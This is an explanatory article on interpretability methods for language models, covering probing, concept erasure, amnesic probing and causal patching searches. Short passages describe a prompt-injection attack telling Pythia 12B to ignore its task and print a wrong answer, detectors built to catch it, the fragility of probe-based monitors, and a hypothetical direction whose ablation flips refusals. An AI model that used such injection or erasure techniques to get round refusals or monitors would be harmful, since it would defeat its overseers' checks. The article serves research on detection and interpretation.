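Researchers often judge a direction by comparing it with random ones. Experiments on GPT-2 small show that the result of this comparison depends heavily on how the random directions are drawn.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, gradually pushed hidden states in a chosen direction instead of ablating them. They expected the output to change little at first when they pushed a real hidden state (a "plateau"), and to change sooner if the push was along a feature. Both expectations seemed to hold. The output changed sooner when they pushed towards another real hidden state than towards a random point drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real hidden states.

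In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with 1,000 pushes of each kind at an early layer. They moved the hidden state in steps of 0.5 and recorded the step at which the final hidden state was changing fastest, which was 41 on average for real targets and 52 for random ones.

The network with two copies of z also has a plateau. As its hidden state moves from (1, 1) to (0, 0), the probability of "yes" stays above 99% for the first three quarters of the way.

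Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from the original hidden state to a target is the target minus the original, so pushing the state along it also subtracts some of the original. If the two states are equally long and perpendicular when measured from the mean, the push is at 45° to the direction that shrinks the original towards the mean. The experiment was therefore partly an ablation of the original state, so its directions were an unfair standard for directions that don't subtract any of that state.

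They replaced the earlier direction with the difference between two hidden states other than the original, and tested about two million tokens at layer 6. The new directions changed the output less than the earlier ones. The advantage of real hidden states over random points with the same covariance also almost vanished, which suggests that subtracting the original state had produced much of the earlier finding.

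Random directions drawn to match the covariance of the hidden states still changed the output much more than isotropic ones, which are equally likely to point anywhere. Lee and Heimersheim also tested directions from sparse autoencoders, models trained to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few learned directions. All of these changed the output more than the isotropic directions, but only some changed it more than the covariance-matched ones, depending on the type of autoencoder and how few directions it used at once. A claim that a direction is more influential than random therefore needs to specify which random directions it was compared with. These results are averages over tokens, and the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

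Every push in this experiment had the same length, so the variance along a direction could not affect how far the hidden state moved. GPT-2 small must therefore respond more strongly, per unit of movement, along the directions in which its hidden states tend to vary. Ablating these directions also tends to move the hidden states farther, which adds to the effect. Matching each extracted direction with a random one of equal variance would correct for the distance moved, but not necessarily for the stronger response.

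## How does it compare with probing?

A probe is trained to predict a labelled property from the network's activations, so it can find a property that the network doesn't use. Causal basis extraction needs no labels because it finds directions by their effect on the output, but it may find influential directions that nobody can name. Amnesic probing combines parts of both methods by starting with a labelled property and then ablating it to see how the output changes.

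### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe may be accurate because of its own training rather than because of anything special in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary was assigned a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on part-of-speech tagging minus its accuracy on the control task.

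| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one is nearly as accurate on meaningless tags. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

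*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so memorising each word's tag is the best possible strategy. Researchers still use control tasks in adapted forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on those, and all 50 real probes beat their controls.

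Passing such a test shows that the information is in the hidden states, but not that the network needs it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense therefore could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For the same network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, accuracy was 82.9%.

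Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started networks from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in a comparable network. So a network can carry information from earlier training even if its current task never required it.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, attributes the problem to training the probe and the network separately. Once the researcher has recorded the hidden states, the network's own task plays no further part. Belinkov also describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers used a probe's gradients to edit a language model's hidden states, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. So a probe can find a feature that the network uses, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it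 has.

### Probes mix in other features

A perfectly accurate probe may still point in the wrong direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for maximum-margin classifiers, which place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Even when a concept has its own coordinates and those coordinates alone separate the labels perfectly, the probe will give weight to unrelated coordinates if these happen to separate the examples nearest the boundary.

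For example, suppose a network's hidden state for a film review has two coordinates, *x* and *y*. The network's output depends only on *y*, which is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The other coordinate is *x* = 2*t* − *y*, where *t* is +1 for a review in the past tense and −1 for one in the present. All four combinations of tense and verdict are equally common, so neither predicts the other.

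The sign of *x* always gives the tense, so a probe can classify tense without *y*. But the reviews nearest the boundary are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the tense and the verdict have the same sign. A probe that reads only *x* has a margin of 1, while one that weights *x* and *y* equally has a margin of 1.41, so training selects the second. Both probes are 100% accurate, but the selected probe's direction is 45° away from the tense coordinate.

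This matters when a researcher ablates the probe's direction to find out whether the network uses tense, though not when the researcher only wants to know the tense. The ablation turns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), which erases the verdict from half of all reviews. The output changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network depends on tense.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed a direct test of whether a network uses a property. If it does, erasing that property from its hidden states should make it worse at its task. Amnesic probing uses labels for the property to choose which directions to erase, then measures how much performance drops. Causal basis extraction instead chooses directions by how much performance drops when they are erased.

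The experiments used BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. Elazar and colleagues chose six grammatical properties:

- each word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on
- its part of speech on a fine scale (45 labels)
- its part of speech on a coarse scale (12 labels)
- whether it belongs to the name of a person, place or similar entity
- whether it begins a phrase
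- whether it ends one

For each property, they trained linear classifiers on BERT's last hidden state, removed the directions those classifiers used, and trained new classifiers on what remained. They repeated this until the best classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered hidden states to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the 768-dimensional space.

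| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
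| Phrase end | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

All figures except the number of directions are percentages. Word accuracy was about 94% before any erasure. It was high because the input included the word BERT had to predict.

Erasing information about parts of speech hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions did. Word prediction did not get worse when information about phrase boundaries was erased, although a probe could find those boundaries about 84% of the time. The rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to word prediction was below 0.1 in absolute value. Elazar and colleagues concluded that how well a probe can decode a property does not predict how much the network uses it.

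That correlation is weak support for the conclusion. With only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant. The correlation also depends on how we score the probes. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy in the table, but always guessing their most common label is right 86.1% of the time. If we rank the properties by how far the probe exceeds that guess, the correlation with the loss of word accuracy rises to 0.77. This higher figure is no more trustworthy, because properties with many labels tend to have low guessing accuracy and also take more directions to erase.

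The phrase boundaries are better evidence, but they also need a qualification. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, as in its training, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and erasing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Erasing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it predicts a missing word.

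A comparison across layers is stronger evidence because the property stays the same. With the word visible, a probe could read the coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. But erasing the part of speech reduced word accuracy by 41 points at layer 11 and slightly improved it at some other layers, a difference that the probe's accuracy doesn't show.

The method can also show how a network uses a property. Erasing coarse part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but its accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Many predictions changed from a grammatical word to an ordinary one, such as from "and" to "rotate". The larger drop for conjunctions makes sense because knowing the part of speech narrows the candidates to a few for a conjunction but to thousands for a noun.

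### Four ways to erase a property

All of these results depend on how well the erasure works. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the repeated train-and-remove procedure described above. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced INLP and explains why one round is not enough. Several directions may each reveal part of the property, so a new classifier can often recover it after the first direction is removed.

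According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), RLACE erases a property by training a linear predictor to recover it while adjusting a linear transformation of limited rank to defeat that predictor. This avoids removing one classifier's direction after another, but it requires adversarial optimisation.

For a property with two values, mean projection subtracts one group's average hidden state from the other's and removes the resulting direction, so it needs no classifier. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, used it to erase gender from word vectors. One projection per pair of groups was enough to stop linear classifiers from separating them, while INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. INLP did better on some measures of gender bias, but adding random projections after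 mean projection produced the same improvement, which showed that some of INLP's apparent benefit had come from damaging the vectors at random.

*LEACE* explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average hidden state. This holds for any convex loss, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes. Mean projection makes these averages equal. LEACE does too, but changes the hidden states as little as possible.

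The two-coordinate film reviews show the difference. Each pair below is a hidden state (*x*, *y*), and the last row gives the average squared distance the erasure moves the hidden state.

| Review | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, favourable | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Past, unfavourable | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
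| Present, unfavourable | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Present, favourable | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

After one round of INLP, a probe can still guess the tense correctly 75% of the time, so INLP continues and erases the whole hidden state. Mean projection removes *x* and keeps *y*. LEACE removes only 2*t*, the part of *x* that carries the tense, and leaves the rest, −*y*. The network's output depends on *y*, so neither mean projection nor LEACE changes it, which is correct for a network that doesn't use tense. RLACE would also remove *x* if restricted to a single perpendicular projection, since no other such projection makes the averages equal.

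Kumar and colleagues found the same failure of INLP in trained classifiers. They trained a classifier on examples that all had the same value of a concept, so the concept could not help with the task. They then ran INLP to erase the concept, using data in which it was correlated with the task. In one test, the task was to spot contradictions in sentence pairs, and the concept was the presence of a negation word. With any such correlation, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier used negation words. In a synthetic task, stopping INLP early left the classifier more sensitive to the concept than before the erasure.

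LEACE still leaves some risk of this kind. If most past-tense reviews were favourable, *y* would itself be a clue to the tense, and no method could erase all linear information about tense without altering *y*. The erasure would then change the network's output even though the network doesn't use tense itself. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a successor, SPLINCE, that erases the concept while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the label for the main task. Using it requires knowing which task information to protect.

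A component can also help distinguish two groups even when its average is the same in both. Suppose it is always 0 in one group, while in the other it is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 the tenth time. Both averages are 0, so a probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from it. But a cutoff at −0.5 would classify all of the first group and 90% of the second correctly, and a later layer could apply such a cutoff. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn about the same weakness in mean projection, where a few outliers can pull a group's average away from most of its members.

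### The 2025 revision

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments for three of the six properties. The table gives word accuracy after each erasure and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. Without any erasure, word accuracy is 94.1%.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
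|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the original experiment, erasing grammatical relations led to a loss of 87 percentage points, compared with 15 using mean projection and 7 using LEACE. For coarse part of speech, the loss falls from 32 points to 7 and 4, respectively. Grammatical relations had seemed to matter most, but with either newer method, fine part of speech matters most by a wide margin.

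A weaker version of the basic finding still holds. BERT does use these properties, since erasing them with either newer method does more damage than removing random directions. In the repeat, INLP failed this control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones INLP found. That comparison was somewhat unfair to INLP, whose directions overlap and so remove less of the hidden state than the same number of random ones. For grammatical relations, the repeat removed 779 directions, and removing that many random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves nothing of the hidden state. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran INLP with the words hidden, removing 738 directions reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425.

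Mean projection and LEACE each removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties, and removing the same number of random directions hardly affected BERT. Both methods leave little for a linear probe to find, but LEACE changes the hidden states less, so it probably gives the better estimate.

A second control supports the newer methods. The researchers gave the true labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output layer. If the erasure had removed only the property, this should repair the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP. Recovery above the original 94% is unsurprising, since Elazar and colleagues had found that retraining with the labels added 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased.

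The revision covers three properties in one small, old model, and its figures come from single runs. But it agrees with the earlier LEACE experiment on LLaMA 7B, in which a cruder erasure also exaggerated the importance of parts of speech. Published results that rely on INLP may therefore overstate how much a model uses a property, possibly by several times.

### Information that models encode but do not express

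Recent studies, including the bracket, hierarchy and time-horizon experiments of 2026, continue to find gaps between the information a probe can detect and the information that affects the output. Another study shows that it can be hard to tell whether such information is unused. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight chat models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In 80 of the questions, the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained only on questions that agreed with common sense recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time. The gap was about as wide in a model with 72 billion parameters as in one with half a billion.

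Ding and Zhang tested whether Qwen2.5-7B ignores this information, using pairs of prompts that differed only in which event was the cause and which the effect. Projecting out the relevant direction near the end of the network removed 96% of the KL divergence between the model's outputs for the two prompts, while removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the output does depend on that direction. But changing the component along it did not reliably correct wrong answers. Replacing the entire hidden state with one from a matched question that agreed with common sense corrected 57% of the wrong answers.

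The form of the question mattered more. The same model was right 98.8% of the time when choosing between two options, one for each causal direction, but 26.3% of the time when answering a plain yes-or-no question. The model can therefore use the information, but does not use it for every question that requires it. An ablation or a causal basis computed only on yes-or-no prompts could have given the direction inside the network a low score, even though the model depends on that information for other prompts.

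Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the format of the question partly gave away the answer in their main test. Stricter controls on Qwen-14B, with 24 questions of each type, ruled out the simplest version of this problem, in which the probe only responds to causal words.

### What each method can conclude

| | Probing | Amnesic probing | Causal basis extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A labelled property | A labelled property | Unlabelled text |
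| How it selects directions | They predict the label | They predict the label | Ablating them changes the output |
| What a positive result shows | Hidden states carry information about the property | The output depends on what was erased, which may include correlated features | The output depends on this component of the hidden state |
| What remains unknown | Whether the network uses it | What else the network uses | What the direction represents |

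If a network carries tense over from its pretrained word vectors but doesn't need it, as in the experiment with past-tense sentences, a probe finds tense easily. Amnesic probing with a careful erasure should show little or no effect. Causal basis extraction would not return tense itself, but it might return a direction that includes some of it, because its directions can tilt towards unused variables with a large variance.

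Suppose a language model tracks whether it is repeating an earlier passage. Its word predictions could depend heavily on this, but a researcher working from standard grammatical annotations would never test for it. Belinkov points out that probing is limited to properties somebody has thought to define, and in practice often to those with existing datasets, many of them in English. Causal basis extraction could rank the direction that encodes repetition near the top without any labels. The user would then have a list of numbers and a score, and would still have to work out what they meant. One way is to read the passages where the activation's component along that direction is unusually large or small. Another is to check which labelled properties predict the component, but this is probing again, and the user could name the direction after a property that is only correlated with the one it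 encodes.

Probing's labels are an advantage when a property is important but rare. Suppose a direction becomes active on one token in 10,000, perhaps when a user asks for something dangerous, and ablating it there changes the output by 5 bits, which could turn a refusal into an answer. If ablation has no effect elsewhere, the average influence is 0.0005 bits, a quarter of that of the weakest directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. A batch of 131,072 tokens would contain only about 13 relevant examples, so the search would have very little data for finding the direction.

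A researcher who suspected that such a direction existed could collect a few hundred dangerous requests and a few hundred harmless ones, find the difference between their average activations, and ablate that direction on the dangerous requests alone. The 5-bit effect would then be obvious. The researcher could also run causal basis extraction on a sample with many dangerous requests, but choosing that sample requires the same knowledge as labeling the requests. Some methods use labels in the causal search itself.

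### When correlation is enough

Many uses of probes don't require the network to use the property the probe detects. Somebody who wants to detect attacks on a language model needs a signal that reliably accompanies attacks, whether or not the model's output depends on it. Hidden states that reveal a writer's gender are also a privacy risk, because anybody with access to them can read the gender even if it doesn't affect the model's output.

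Belrose and colleagues tested one such detector in the same paper as causal basis extraction. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, and some prompts also included an attack, an instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. They used the tuned lens to record the probability of each possible answer at every layer, then applied a standard outlier detector fitted only to normal prompts. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored 0.98 or more on five datasets, but no more than 0.73 on one set of easy science questions.

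Causal evidence about how the model uses its hidden state added little to detection. A simpler detector did as well or better without it on nearly every dataset, by measuring only how far a prompt's hidden state at the middle layer was from those of normal prompts.

Detectors of this kind depend on a correlation that may fail on new inputs. Ding and Zhang trained probes on five wordings of their questions. Each probe was at least 95% accurate on its own wording but averaged only 67% on the others. Probes moved to a second set of causal questions were 84% to 91% accurate at layer 24, but only 51% to 61% accurate at layer 16. Neither accuracy nor an ablation on the original data would have revealed this difference, so anyone who uses a probe as a monitor has to test it on the kinds of input it will receive in use.

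## Can a causal search find the direction for a chosen concept?

A causal search can target a chosen concept. It copies the component along a candidate direction from one input's activations to another's, and looks for a direction where this changes the output the way changing the concept would. Such searches readily find directions with strong effects, but it is harder to show that the network itself uses those directions for the concept.

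### Causal Direction Extraction

Fabien Roger, then at SaferAI, proposed Causal Direction Extraction in a forum post that predates *LEACE*. The method takes pairs of sentences that differ in one concept and looks for a single direction that brings the output for one sentence as close as possible to the output for the other. Despite the similar name, causal basis extraction is a separate method, which looks for the directions that change the output most.

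Take the pair "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". The model processes both sentences up to a chosen layer. At every position, the patch then replaces the "his" component along **v** with the "her" component:

**h**′ = **h**_his + ⟨**h**_her − **h**_his, **v**⟩ **v**

If **v** carries all the information about gender, and the sentences differ in nothing else, the later layers should now predict what they would have predicted after "her". Gradient descent adjusts **v** to minimise the KL divergence, taken in both directions, between the actual prediction and the one after "her".

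One can also score a direction by its effect on the probability of a single word. Suppose the model gives "pink" a probability of 10% after "her" and 2% after "his". If the patch raises the 2% to 8%, it has covered six of the eight percentage points between them, a success rate of 75%.

Roger tested the method on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, using simple training sentences such as "She took", where the next word should be "her". The test sentences were harder: some prompted the model for a favourite colour, some required a pronoun for "Arden", who loves either to dance or to fight, and some were in French. Directions from ordinary probes failed, doing almost as badly as the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". RLACE transferred to the harder sentences and partly to French, although its training data was all English. Causal Direction Extraction did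 slightly better and took about 15 minutes, while RLACE took a few hours.

In the comments, Roger played down the advantage over RLACE, whose results varied between runs and may have been worse by chance. He also reported that using the difference between the two groups' average hidden states worked nearly as well as RLACE and took almost no compute.

The search worked less well for other concepts. A direction for American political parties worked poorly and had side effects on gender. A direction for whether a prompt was full of false statements worked to some extent in GPT-J, but less well in a smaller GPT-2 model.

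Roger later added a note to the post saying that two further experiments had lowered his enthusiasm. When he made pairs automatically by swapping pronouns and names in web text, the method did much worse, while LEACE and mean projection still worked reasonably well. Ablating the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests.

The first result may arise because the patched run has to reproduce the other sentence's whole output, so any difference between the sentences besides gender counts as an error. But the objective doesn't penalize a direction for carrying more than the concept. Roger points out that a patch carrying everything in the hidden state would score 100%, so he also measured effects on unrelated concepts.

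### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general method, *distributed alignment search*, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first states a small causal model, which is an algorithm the network might be carrying out, with named intermediate variables. The method then looks for perpendicular subspaces of the hidden state that behave like those variables.

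Their simplest example is a network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true". The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden state is the input rotated by 20°. The proposed causal model has one variable for each input and answers "true" when both variables are 1.

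One test uses a base input of (0, 1) and a source input of (1, 1). In the causal model, replacing the base's first variable with the source's makes both variables 1, so the answer becomes "true". The same swap in the network should also produce "true".

| | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
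| Base, with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base, with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Copying h₁ gives the wrong answer because each hidden coordinate mixes the two inputs. Rotating the hidden states back by 20° separates them, giving (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which the network classifies as "true". This is the same as patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34).

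Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so the search learns it by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights frozen. It makes many swaps and adjusts the rotation to make the network's output after each swap match the causal model's. The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps after which the two outputs match. A researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) automated the choice of number by learning a mask that sets how much of each rotated coordinate to swap, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

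Geiger and colleagues first tried the search on a small network that receives four objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. With those two comparisons as variables, the learned rotation reached 100% accuracy in the first layer. The best match using ordinary neurons reached 73%, where guessing gives 50%. A rival causal model, with a variable for the identity of the first object, stayed close to chance. (All these are accuracies on the swaps used to train the rotation.)

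Their second experiment shows why a perfect score can mislead. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search again reached 100%, this time with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. But a second rotation split the supposed entailment subspace into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 98%, so the subspace stored the words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the object-matching network did no better than chance, so that network seems to store the comparison itself.

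Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed on small networks, but when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, it found subspaces that could steer the output. A large enough hidden layer contains directions that have the effect the researcher is searching for, whether or not training produced them.

### A successful patch through an unused direction

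Makelov and colleagues described how this can also happen in trained networks. A direction passes the patching test if its component differs between the two inputs and changing that component can change the output. These two properties can come from different sources.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first, *x*, is +1 for a past-tense sentence and −1 for a present-tense one, but the rest of the network ignores it. The second, *y*, is 0 for every sentence, but the output would change if it were anything else. The network therefore makes no use of tense here. Now patch from a past-tense sentence, (1, 0), into a present-tense one, (−1, 0):

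| Part patched | Hidden state afterwards | Change in *y* |
|---|---|---|
| *x* alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| *y* alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal, (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two sentences differ by 1.41 along the diagonal, entirely because of *x*. The patch moves the hidden state by that amount along the diagonal, which changes *x* and *y* equally. The output changes as though the network used tense information from this hidden state, although copying the entire state has no effect. Makelov and colleagues call *x* causally disconnected and *y* dormant, and prove that an equal mixture of the two gives the strongest patch of this kind. Ablating the diagonal would disturb *y* in the same way, so this example is also the extreme case of the unequal-variance problem in causal basis extraction.

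Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives an object. The model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second in the first clause. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this position information inside the feed-forward block of layer 8. Earlier research had found no significant role for that block in this task, but it has many disconnected directions. It holds 3,072 numbers and writes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions can't affect anything later.

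They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A result of 0% means no change, 100% means the average preference is gone, and a negative percentage means the preference grew.

| Part patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

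In the feed-forward block, patching along the learned direction removed nearly half of the preference, although patching the whole block slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when its disconnected part was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's own computation, based on further experiments.

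The finding may also explain an earlier result from other researchers, that changing a weight matrix can alter what a model recalls even when that matrix doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of this kind, so the edit may work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that inputs produce variation in many directions, and that there is no reason all of it should be able to affect later layers. A good representation will usually have some part that is disconnected from later layers, and ordinary patching copies that part too.

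Wu and colleagues support this with the earlier toy network, whose hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*) and whose output weights are (0, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues regard the third coordinate as the faithful one. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the connected part alone raises it only to 1.8, a fifth of that change. By this test, the faithful direction would count as an illusion.

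Their figure depends on leaving the connected part at its original length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues specify a patch along the subspace that this part spans, which means rescaling the part to length one. Patching along the unit vector (0, 0.89, 0.45) gives an output of exactly 5, so the faithful direction passes. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger.

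Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish the faithful direction in this network from the one that Makelov and colleagues call illusory. The output depends on only one direction, so the two have the same connected part after rescaling, and both pass. Without rescaling, both fail, and the faithful direction keeps less of its effect (20%) than the other does (40%). Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are arbitrary in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, they say, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

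Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time, but patching the feed-forward direction changed its answer on only 4.2% of prompts. They often see interchange accuracies of around 85% in their own research on larger models, so they read 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure logits because several components usually share a signal, and three components that each removed half of the preference would together reverse the answer.

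The comparison with the whole block doesn't depend on either the test or the accuracy. Replacing everything in the block with its values from the other prompt doesn't reduce the model's preference for the right name. The learned direction may therefore reveal something GPT-2 could do, but it doesn't show that this block normally passes on the position of the names. Wu and colleagues might still call a well-supported case evidence of latent causal structure, but the model may not normally use that structure.

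### Can a part have more effect than the whole?

In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz turned this comparison into a general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Copying a whole hidden state involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on from that place. They asked why a learned direction often has a larger effect than copying the whole state.

For small changes, the answer is short. Let **Δ** be the difference between the two hidden states, and let **w** be the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden state. Patching along a unit vector **v** changes the output by about

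⟨**v**, **w**⟩ ⟨**v**, **Δ**⟩

Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives ⟨**w**, **Δ**⟩, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the remaining directions together push the output back. For example, with **Δ** = (1, 0) and **w** = (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between **Δ** and **w** has an effect of 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21. The inputs differ only along (1, 0), so the higher-scoring direction does not represent the variable more cleanly.

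If θ is the angle between **w** and **Δ**, the largest possible effect of one direction is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° at the last hidden state before the output. At that angle, a single direction can have up to about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

Distributed alignment search comes close to that limit. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises. Across 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the learned directions at the last hidden state had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect ranged from 1.6 to 3 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, to target the effect of the whole state instead of the largest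 effect, the learned directions' effect came within a median of 3% of that target.

In six smaller models, the effect of patching a learned direction also exceeded that of copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had an effect although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess, so learned patches often work by making later words attend to a place they would otherwise attend to very little.

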